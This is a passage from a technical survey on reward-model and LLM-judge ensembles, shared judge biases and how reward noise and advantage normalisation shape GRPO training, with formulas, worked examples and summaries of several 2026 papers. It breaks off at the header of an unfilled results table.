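The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so the same bound applies to the expected overstatement.

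The next table uses $s=1$ and $K=32$. Its last two columns apply the toy model of Gao and colleagues, in which true quality and errors are both normally distributed and quality has variance 1.

| Judges | Variance $v$ | Bound on overstatement | Overstatement in the toy model | True quality of the choice in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
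| Unlimited, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |

Four independent judges do much better than an unlimited number whose errors are correlated. The bound is loose in this model because the selected answers tend to be good as well as overrated. In simulations of the same kind, Afrin and Shihab found that overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

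The toy model also suggests that averaging corrects scores more than it improves the choice of answer. Averaging four correlated judges instead of using one cuts the overstatement by 31% but raises the chosen answer's quality by only 11%. With a perfect judge, the quality would be 2.07.

Searching more answers can undo the gain from averaging. The bound depends on $v \log K$, so it returns to 2.63 when four correlated judges choose from 256 answers instead of 32, or when an unlimited number of correlated judges choose from 1,024. The bound also assumes that the errors stay as well behaved on the answers the search finds, which is harder to guarantee when a policy keeps changing in response to the scores.

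### A test on arithmetic problems

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each. They scored the solutions with five reward models from three families, tried all 31 combinations of the models, and kept 120 problems for the final test.

Averaging all five reward models reduced overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) compared with the average single model. It also raised the share of problems where the chosen solution was correct by 0.028 (0.003 to 0.058), or about three more problems out of 120. As in the toy model, averaging made the scores less overstated but improved the choices only a little.

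No other combining rule was reliably better than the plain mean at choosing correct solutions:

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimise the variance of the error | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

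These rules differ by only a few problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for one of them. SmolLM2 solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and for most problems none of its 32 solutions was right, so few problems could show a difference. All the data came from one task and one weak generator. Still, the single reward model's result qualifies Kohli's finding that one judge can match a panel. Afrin and Shihab picked that model without using the test problems, as a developer would have to, and it got the fewest problems right.

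In an earlier test with a wider range of prompts and two small generators, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using four reward models instead of one reduced overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other. The shortfall in quality compared with the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. They measured quality with another reward model, so these figures include that model's errors.

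### When more reward models lead to the right answer

Apple's *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a theorem about reward models drawn independently from one training process, for example by repeating it with different seeds. Let $\bar r$ be the average of all the reward models the process could produce, and $r^*$ the true reward. Suppose a policy is optimal for the usual KL-penalised objective with the mean of $n$ such models as the reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward this policy earns approaches that of the optimal policy for $\bar r$, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

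The ensemble approaches the best possible policy if the reward models are unbiased, so that $\bar r = r^*$, but if they share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best under the biased reward. For example, if all the reward models share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each also has an individual error with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of the mean is $\sqrt{0.25 + 1/n}$. This is 1.12 for one model, 0.71 for four, 0.56 for sixteen and 0.51 for a hundred.

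The theorem assumes independent draws, but it is still compatible with the correlation formula. Each draw's error includes the same difference between $\bar r$ and $r^*$, so the errors are correlated even though the draws are independent. In the example, the correlation is 0.2.

The theorem is also little help in deciding how many reward models are enough, because its worst-case constant grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the constant can be almost five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't run experiments on ensembles, so the case for unbiased reward models has to rest on other work.

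The evidence mostly goes against the assumption that judges have no bias in common. If that were true, the errors of separately trained judges would be roughly uncorrelated, but Scarinci and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.34 even between judges from different families. This is only an indirect test, because those judges don't come from a single training process. Eisenstein and colleagues found a drift towards lists even with separately pretrained reward models, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

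### Judges that prefer AI-written papers

Researchers at Meta found what may be a bias shared by models from different companies. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model graders rate AI-written text above the writing of human experts. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) gives the figures from a September Meta blog post. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared the two versions in both orders.

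Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judge preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. Because this was a majority in every pairing, averaging the two judges' verdicts would not have removed the preference.

Explicit criteria made the judges' shared bias stronger. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time. According to Meta, the early rubrics tended to penalise experts for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency. It is easier to list the topics an introduction should mention in a rubric than to describe good judgement about what to omit.

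The researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. On papers held out from the revision, the experts' average lead rose from −4.2 to +2.76 points over seven rounds. This shows that better criteria can reverse a preference that averaging would preserve. But the researchers assumed that the experts' versions were better, and the revision would have shifted the scores in the experts' favor even if they weren't. The 38 human judgements that Novaknown describes compare a trained writing model with its untrained version, so they don't test this assumption.

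A preference for AI-written text can also be correct. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI-written reviews of academic papers better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. An AI judge preferred the AI reviews in most blind comparisons, and so did former journal editors, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The AI judge's preference is credible in this case because the editors shared it.

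*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared a single prompt with a series of structured steps as ways to have a language model analyse a collection of documents. Judges from three model families all preferred the structured version, by margins between 7.6% and 32.0%, but four human experts who didn't know which version was which were split. The judges may have agreed because they shared a preference for visible structure, in which case their agreement isn't strong confirmation that the structured version was better.

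### What outside evidence can add

Exact checks are the most dependable outside evidence where they are available. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues generated coding tasks to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They kept a task only if a weak model usually failed it and a strong one usually solved it. In one version they decided this by running the solutions against tests, and in the other a language model compared the solutions with the correct answer. The table shows the trained model's scores:

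| How solutions were checked when choosing tasks | Competition problems (%) | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.8 | 21.0 |
| Language-model judge | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Running the tests | 42.8 | 34.0 |

Training on tasks chosen by the judge made the model worse at competition problems than it was before. The experiment used only one judge, but a panel that shared the judge's errors would have had the same weakness.

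However, exact checks cover only part of what people want. A program can confirm the final number in a solution without showing whether the explanation is clear. Exact checks also can't help choose among answers that all fail, as happened when Afrin and Shihab tried the programming benchmark HumanEval and none of their generator's programs passed.

Human labels cover more kinds of answer, but they are noisy, and noise in the reference looks just like an error that all the judges share. If the reference rates an answer too low, every judge appears to have rated it too high. For four judges with $s=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the true effective number is 1.6, but it appears to be 1.3 when measured against a reference with a noise variance of 0.5.

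Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two references. They measure the judges' mean error against each reference and multiply the two results, so the noise in the references cancels on average. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, a single noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.63 and two references gave 0.62.

The correction works only if the references make independent errors. Two groups of human labellers who both favour long answers would pass that bias on. Two reward models are not a safe substitute either, because they can disagree even about which answers are better. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two reward models from different families had a correlation of −0.21.

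A guarantee also requires a lot of outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on overstatement that uses two references and doesn't assume normally distributed errors. With 80 pairs of GSM8K solutions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance they wanted to measure was typically 0.017. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. Kohli cites a proof that combining a judge's verdicts with human labels can at best halve the number of labels required when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

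People can still find shared errors with fewer labels if they check cases on which the judges agree. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert settle the 1,416 cases in which the panel's majority contradicted the generator's label. This raised the estimated accuracy of the labels from 90.5% to 97.9%. They estimated that all the remaining errors were in cases where the majority and the generator agreed. They could estimate these errors only because an expert also checked 400 of those cases and found 12 mistakes.

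None of the mistakes were among the 100 cases on which all 21 judges agreed, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. Sending only disputed cases to people would have made the labels more accurate but provided no evidence about the errors that the panel and generator shared.

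## How noise in the reward affects the policy update

GRPO trains the policy on advantages rather than raw scores. An advantage compares an answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt, so an error in the reward matters only when it changes that comparison. Some errors cancel in the comparison and others only slow training, but an error that consistently favors certain answers can teach the policy the wrong behavior.

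### From reward to advantage

Write the reward for answer $i$ as $r_i = q_i + e_i$, where $q_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ the error. GRPO's advantage then becomes

$$A_i = \frac{(q_i - \bar q) + (e_i - \bar e)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers have true qualities of 2, 4, 4 and 6. If the reward model scores them correctly, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If it overrates the first answer by 3 points and underrates the last by 1, the rewards are 5, 4, 4 and 5, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training then reinforces the worst answer as strongly as the best one and makes the two middle answers less likely.

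If quality varies across answers with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and the error varies independently with variance $v$, the correlation between advantage and quality within a group is

$$\mathrm{corr}(A,q) = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + v}}$$

In the next table, $\sigma_q$ and the noise in a single judgement are both 1, and $v$ for correlated judges comes from the formula in the previous section. The last column shows how often the advantage has the wrong sign if quality and error are normally distributed.

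| Judgements averaged | Error variance $v$ | Correlation with quality | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.71 | 25% |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Unlimited, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 20% |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 0.89 | 15% |

With one judgement per answer, a quarter of the updates move an answer's probability in the wrong direction. Averaging four judgements with independent errors reduces that share to 15%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share stays above 15% no matter how many judgements are averaged.

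An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt does no harm, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, like the shifts that PIRA's instructions can cause. Methods that don't subtract a group mean get the same result on average. If $c$ is the common offset, its contribution to the expected update is

$$c\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

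because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, use this argument to show that rewards earned before an action can't affect the expected update for that action. A single batch contains only a few answers, though, so an offset that nobody subtracts still adds variance.

The error cancels only if it is the same for every answer. In the example of the note to the neighbour, adding a point to both notes does not change either note's advantage, but if the judge adds a point only for warmth, the advantage of the vague note B rises.

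### Noise that changes and errors that stay

A judge that writes out its assessment may give the same answer a 7 on one run and a 9 on the next. If these errors average to zero for every answer, they also average to zero in the update, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The errors can push individual steps in the wrong direction, but over many steps they cancel and the policy moves in the direction it would have taken without them, so the noise mainly makes training slower.

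If the error is instead fixed, for example because the reward model always gives warm notes an extra point, the policy receives that point each time it writes one. Training then in effect maximises $q + e$ instead of $q$, and longer training makes the problem worse.

The noise from a reward model's random training seed counts as fixed error here, because the policy trains against one finished model whose errors don't change during the run. Training the reward model again with another seed would produce different errors, so averaging several separately trained models can remove errors that the policy might have exploited. Averaging repeated runs of one judge mostly reduces the number of training steps needed.

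*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually clear evidence about redrawn noise because the source of the noise is known. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained language models on Reddit threads in which someone asks for film, book or music recommendations and several people reply. An earlier method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards the model for listing titles that this person named. In the main film dataset, an average of 5.3 people answered each request, and they rarely agreed. The random choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

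Their own method, ReMaRk, rewards a title if any of the people named it. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk needed 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the level Rank-GRPO reached after 2,000 steps. When they trained both methods until neither improved, the difference on film requests was much smaller. ReMaRk led by 0.14 points with 2 billion parameters, 0.83 with 4 billion and 0.08 with 9 billion, and only the lead with 4 billion is clearly distinguishable from zero. Removing the noise mostly saved time, as the theory predicts, but part of the gain comes from ReMaRk sampling every request equally often.

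The same distinction appears in studies of verifiers, which mark answers right or wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of noise and model families, and its results fit the prediction that noise mainly affects learning speed as long as the rewards stay informative. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added systematic errors to an accurate verifier by making it accept or reject answers that contained a chosen pattern. Some of these errors only delayed training, but others stopped progress early or made the policy collapse.

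A systematic error does less damage if the policy can't learn to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs. The tests inflated the training reward, but the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems didn't change. But when a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

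### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Redrawn noise leaves the expected update unchanged if the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which noise increases. When noise and quality have equal spread, the standard deviation is $\sqrt2$ times its noise-free value, so the part of the advantage that reflects quality shrinks to about 71% of its noise-free size. Averaging four independent judgements raises this to 89%. These figures match the correlations in the table above.

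A smaller advantage slows learning, but it also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which keeps its full strength. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that this can leave the policy at a worse end point. They consider rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $f^+$ be the chance that the verifier credits a wrong answer, $f^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one, and $p$ the share of the policy's answers that are right. The gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers then falls from 1 to $1-f^+-f^-$, and after each round of training the new share is

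$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\left(-\frac{1-f^+-f^-}{\lambda\sqrt{m(1-m)}}\right)}, \qquad m = f^+ + (1-f^+-f^-)\,p$$

where $p_0$ is the starting policy's share, $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient and $m$ is the average observed reward. Noise always lowers the value at which $p$ settles, though the policy still ends up better than it started.

How much the noise lowers accuracy depends heavily on the KL penalty. If a policy starts with 20% right answers and the verifier errs 10% of the time in each direction, repeated rounds with $\lambda = 1$ lead to 68% right answers without noise and 55% with it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both figures are above 99.9%. So for a weakly penalised policy, it is still a good approximation to say that redrawn noise mostly slows learning. El Mansouri and colleagues also estimated the error rates of a real reward model and corrected the updates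 for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when the answers are equally good. Suppose four such answers receive rewards of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. Their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, the same as if the rewards had been 2, 4, 4 and 6. There is nothing to learn from this prompt, but the noise in its rewards affects the policy update as much as a real difference in quality would.

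Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division, so these four answers would have advantages of only −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also left out the division when they trained policies on graded rubric scores in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. The drawback is that prompts with widely spread rewards dominate each batch, whether or not the spread reflects quality.

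### Why too little spread slows learning

Averaging is useful when it removes noise, but it can also shrink real differences between answers. This can slow training because the gradient of the expected reward shrinks with the spread of rewards, as Razin and colleagues show in the result introduced in the first section. A small initial gradient alone would still allow a slow start followed by rapid progress. But they also prove that the higher derivatives shrink, so the gradient can't recover quickly once training begins.

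They also construct two extreme reward models for any starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but scores them so close together that training can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one excellent answer far above the rest, and the policy soon learns to give that answer. In best-of-n selection, the accurate model would always be the better choice, because only the order of the scores matters. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate the answers that one policy tends to give but score another policy's answers nearly alike.

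Averaging repeated runs of one judge leaves the spread unchanged, but averaging different judges can reduce it. If one judge puts the direct note A a point above B and another puts the warm note B a point above A, the mean is a tie, and the policy learns nothing from a difference that both judges noticed. For $K$ judges whose scores have equal spread and correlate at $c$ across answers, the mean keeps this share of the spread:

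$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{(K-1)\,c}{K}$$

Averaging four judges with $c = 0.5$ keeps 62.5% of the spread. Since the minimum training time is proportional to the spread to the power −1/3, this loss raises it by only about 17%, and some of the lost spread will have been the judges' individual errors. A moderate amount of flattening is therefore acceptable in exchange for less noise. However, if judges apply opposing standards, their mean may be nearly flat. Razin and colleagues point out that combining reward models can also prevent flatness, because a model that separates the answers can make up for one that doesn't.

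Flattening is even less serious in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If averaging halves every gap between answers, it also halves the standard deviation, and the advantages don't change. The advantages get worse only if the gaps shrink more than the noise does. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, which compares answers within a group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps directly affected the advantages.

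### Smoothing rewards within a group

GraphAE, from June 2026, averages across answers instead of across judgements. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, start from the idea that similar answers should get similar rewards. They measure similarity with the reward model's internal representation $z_i$ of each answer, the same one from which its last layer computes the score, and replace the rewards $r_i$ with the values $x_i$ that minimise

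$$\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2 + \gamma \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The first sum keeps each value close to its original reward, and the second pulls the values of similar answers together. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull, and $h$ is the median distance between answers in the group. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, two almost identical answers with rewards of 2 and 4 move to 2.67 and 3.33. An unrelated third answer keeps its reward of 3.6, so it now ranks first.

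GraphAE reduces differences in reward between answers that the reward model represents as similar. Because the reward model is scalar, none of these differences come from noise that is redrawn each time an answer is scored. Some are fixed errors, and removing them helps. Others reflect real differences in quality, as when two solutions differ by a single wrong digit. Smoothing doesn't correct an error shared by a whole group of similar answers. For example, if the reward model overrates a group of warm notes, they all remain overrated.

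With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, GraphAE still raised GRPO's win rate substantially, from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and from 35.9% to 44.2% on AlpacaEval. Li, Fu and Guo also tested uniform smoothing, which moves every reward the same fraction of the way to the group mean. GRPO's division cancels uniform smoothing exactly, so if they used the division, any difference between this baseline and plain GRPO is due to chance. Uniform smoothing at four strengths gave AlpacaEval win rates between 34.0% and 36.1%, a range far too narrow to explain GraphAE's result.

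Much of GraphAE's smoothing cancels in the same way. Two answers at the median distance have a similarity weight of 0.61, so the method pulls the entire group towards its mean, and the division then spreads it out again. Only the uneven part of the smoothing changes the advantages, and this part depends on the reward model's representations. When Li, Fu and Guo shuffled those representations among the answers, the policy did worse than with plain GRPO. When they used the policy's representations instead, it improved less than with the reward model's.

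They attribute the gains to noise reduction, partly because groups whose rewards varied most under plain GRPO benefited most. The average reward rose by 10.4 in those groups and fell by 1.4 in the groups with the least variation. However, variation across answers may reflect real differences in quality rather than noise. Groups with a wide spread are also more likely to contain an unusually bad answer, so a fresh sample would often score higher even with the same method. Measured more directly, the smoothing reversed the order of 6.25% of answer pairs, but nobody checked whether the new order was better.

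### Averaging before or after the division

With several judges, a program can average the rewards and then compute one set of advantages, or compute advantages for each judge and average those. Without the division, the results are identical. With it, they can differ completely:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X's scores | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge Y's scores | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
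| Advantage, rewards averaged first | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Advantage, each judge scaled first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the rewards first gives more influence to a judge who uses a wider range of scores, which is sensible here if judge Y's tiny differences are noise. Scaling first gives both judges equal weight, so Y's difference of a tenth of a point cancels X's difference of two points.

The recommendation study shows the opposite danger. Suppose 40 people answered a request, and the only match between their answers and the model's eight lists is one title, which one person named and one list contains. The average reward is 1/40 for that list and zero for the rest. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this into an advantage of about 2.5, as large as if all 40 people had named the title. If the program computes advantages for each person first and then averages them, the list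 gets 2.5 from one person and zero from the other 39, for an average of 0.06.

Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging over people leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance, provided that the divisor used for scaling doesn't depend on the group's own rewards. GRPO's divisor does depend on them, so the proof doesn't cover averaging rewards before group scaling. Averaging the advantages after scaling leaves Rank-GRPO's expected update unchanged, and it raised recall, the share of people's suggested titles that the model listed, by 0.93 points. Averaging the rewards before scaling raised recall by 1.56 points, but this version also sampled every request equally often, which added 0.16 points by itself.

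The theoretical danger therefore didn't make averaging first a worse choice in this test. But it may have contributed to one failure, in a run that used another model and didn't control the length of the lists. In that run, averaging first made training diverge, and the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids most of the distortion, because a single group hardly affects that standard deviation. With this divisor, recall rose steadily as Li, Jiang and colleagues averaged over more people, and was 1.4 points higher with all of them than with one. The trend disappeared when they divided by each group's standard deviation instead.

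### Guarding the sign of an advantage

An advantage's sign determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, so a small error matters most when the advantage is close to zero. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (April 2026) use this fact in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model. For each answer, they ask how much the value head's weights would have to change to flip the advantage's sign.

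If the score is $w\cdot h_j + b$, where $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of answer $j$, then the advantage without division is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, and the offset $b$ cancels. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can shift the advantage by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

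SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the advantage's worst value under any change of length $\epsilon$. This lowers the advantage of a high-scoring answer more when the answer is unlike the others in its group. For example, suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the first is at a distance of 1 from the group's average representation, its $\Delta$ is 0.5 and its advantage falls to 0.3. If the second is at a distance of 5, its $\Delta$ is 0.1 and its advantage falls to −0.5.

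Ono and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ so that a set share of the answers in each batch fall below it, then reverse the sign of those answers' advantages. In one set of experiments the share was 40%. In the toy calculation above, only 25% of signs were wrong when noise equaled spread, so a setting of 40% would probably reverse many correct signs too. The reversals also raise the probability of some answers that the reward model scored below average.

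In tests against a gold reward model, SignCert-PO did well even where the ordinary reward model was weak. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat human-written summaries 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. With a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same (66.0% and 66.9%), while another method that also changes the reward model's training reached 78.3%. The share of wrong signs stayed lower than under Dr. GRPO throughout training. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold score, which a developer couldn't do without a gold model.

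SignCert-PO guards against errors that a slightly different value head would have avoided. $\Delta_j$ also predicted fairly well which advantage signs would stay the same if the entire reward model changed, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But an answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin has a large $\Delta_j$, so the method barely changes its advantage. A large error on one answer can also move the group mean far enough to flip the signs of others. The method also needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues made the penalty very weak, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

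### Another judgement or another answer

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on judging each answer more times or on sampling more answers. Both reduce the variance of the update, and a standard result on two-stage sampling shows how to divide the money between them. Survey statisticians use the same result to decide how many people to interview in each town.

Let $\sigma_q$ be the quality spread, $\sigma_e$ the noise in one judgement, $c_a$ the cost of generating an answer and $c_j$ the cost of judging it once. With $n$ answers and $k$ independent judgements of each, the variance of an average over the answers and the total cost are

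$$V = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}{n}, \qquad C = n\,(c_a + k\,c_j)$$

For a fixed budget $C$, the variance is proportional to

$$(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/k)(c_a + k c_j) = \sigma_q^2 c_a + \sigma_e^2 c_j + k\,\sigma_q^2 c_j + \frac{\sigma_e^2 c_a}{k}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $k$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of judgements per answer:

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_q}\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_j}}$$

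The policy update is also an average over answers, so the result approximately applies to it, as long as the noise doesn't depend on how strongly an answer affects the policy's weights. Group scaling makes the approximation less exact.

Suppose that generating an answer costs four times as much as judging it, and that the budget is 1,200 judgements' worth. With $\sigma_q = 1$:

| Judgements per answer | Answers | Variance if $\sigma_e = 1$ | Variance if $\sigma_e = 2$ |
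|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.0083 | 0.0208 |
| 2 | 200 | **0.0075** | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.0083 | **0.0133** |
| 16 | 60 | 0.0177 | 0.0208 |

When the noise equals the spread, two judgements are best, but they improve on a single judgement by only 10%. When the noise is twice the spread, four judgements cut the variance by more than a third. Sixteen judgements are never worth the extra compute here. A judge that reasons at length may use as much compute as generating the answer, and then even two judgements are worthwhile only if the noise is clearly larger than the spread.

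Correlated errors lower the best number further, because repeated judgements reduce only the part that the judgements don't share. If the errors correlate at $\rho$, the shared part varies from answer to answer just as quality does, and the formula becomes

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_e^2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_j}}$$

When noise and spread are equal, $\rho = 0.5$, and the costs are unchanged, $k^*$ falls from 2 to about 1.2, so one judgement is enough. More answers won't remove the shared error either, but will only give a more precise estimate of an update that is partly wrong.

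The formula doesn't determine whether the additional answers should go to the same prompt or to new ones. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept the total number of answers fixed and varied the number per prompt. At some points in training, the error in the estimated update depended strongly on the number per prompt, so the paper proposes adjusting the group size as training proceeds. Very small groups also weaken the update, because the mean that GRPO subtracts from each answer's reward includes that reward. Before any division, this multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, which leaves 75% of its full size with four answers and 98% with 64.

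In the recommendation data, adding judgements is clearly better than adding lists. For the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, the reward's standard deviation was 0.175 across the people who replied and 0.022 across the model's lists, a ratio of eight. Even if comparing a list with one more person's titles took as much compute as generating a new list, the formula would give eight as the best number of comparisons per list, which is more than the average number of replies. The comparison is actually a lookup that takes little compute, so it makes sense to use every reply. When Li, Jiang and colleagues instead doubled the number of lists per request under Rank-GRPO, recall didn't improve.

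## What happens to policies trained on criteria-guided rewards

Benchmarks for reward models usually test whether a judge can pick the best of a few fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the judge has to score many similar answers from a policy that keeps changing in response to the scores. A judge can therefore do well on benchmarks and still train a weak policy. CE-RM, which researchers at Peking University and Alibaba released in January 2026, is an attempt to solve this problem.

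Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, criticize two features of existing judges. Many compare answers in pairs, which is an inefficient way to score a whole group. Many also write their criteria after reading an answer, so they may judge two answers to the same question by different standards. CE-RM writes one list of criteria from the question alone, then scores each answer separately against that list, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

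Before training CE-RM, Hu and colleagues tried the idea on Qwen3-Max, a large general model. The table shows its accuracy in per cent:

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers per question) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None requested | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Written separately for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One list for all answers | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

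The advantage of a shared list over separate lists grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of answers rises. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the number of answers may not be the reason.

### Why a shared list makes comparisons less noisy

Training depends on the differences between scores. For two answers A and B, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

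If the judge writes a new list of criteria for each answer, the noise in the two scores is independent and their covariance is zero. With a shared list, an unusually strict set of criteria lowers both scores, so the covariance is positive and that part of the noise cancels in the difference between them, as do the shifts from PIRA's shared instructions.

Hu and colleagues measured how much noise the choice of criteria adds. When CE-RM scored an answer four times under one list, the variance was 0.181. When it wrote a new list each time, the variance was 0.441. The difference, 0.260, comes from the criteria and makes up 59% of the total. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the shifts that a list causes in the two answers' scores, then a shared list gives

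$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = 2(0.181) + 2(0.260)(1-\rho)$$

Separate lists give a variance of 0.88. A shared list reduces this to 0.36 if it always shifts both answers' scores equally, and to 0.62 if $\rho = 0.5$. But $\rho$ can also be negative. In the example of the two notes to the neighbour, a list that emphasises warmth raises the vague note's score and lowers the direct note's score. At $\rho = -0.5$ the variance would be 1.14, which is worse than with separate lists. Hu and colleagues don't report $\rho$, but the higher accuracy with shared lists suggests that it is usually positive.

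### Training CE-RM and training policies with it

CE-RM has 4 billion parameters and learns from about 5,700 preference pairs. For each question, it writes four lists of criteria and scores both answers twice with each list. Comparing each score of the preferred answer with each score of the rejected answer gives four comparisons per list, and the list's reward is the share in which the preferred answer scores higher. The reward for each score of the preferred answer is the share of the rejected answer's scores that it beats. The reward for each score of the rejected answer is the share of the preferred answer's scores that it stays below.

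Suppose that under one list of criteria, the preferred answer gets scores of 8 and 6.5 and the rejected answer gets 7 and 6. The preferred answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. The score of 8 gets a reward of 1 because it beats both of the rejected answer's scores, and the score of 6.5 gets 0.5 because it beats only one. GRPO compares lists only with other lists, and scorings only with other scorings of the same answer. Rubric-ARROW alternates between training one model to write lists and another to score answers, whereas CE-RM trains a single model to do both at once.

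Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps and tested it on Arena-Hard:

| Reward model | Answers per group | Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
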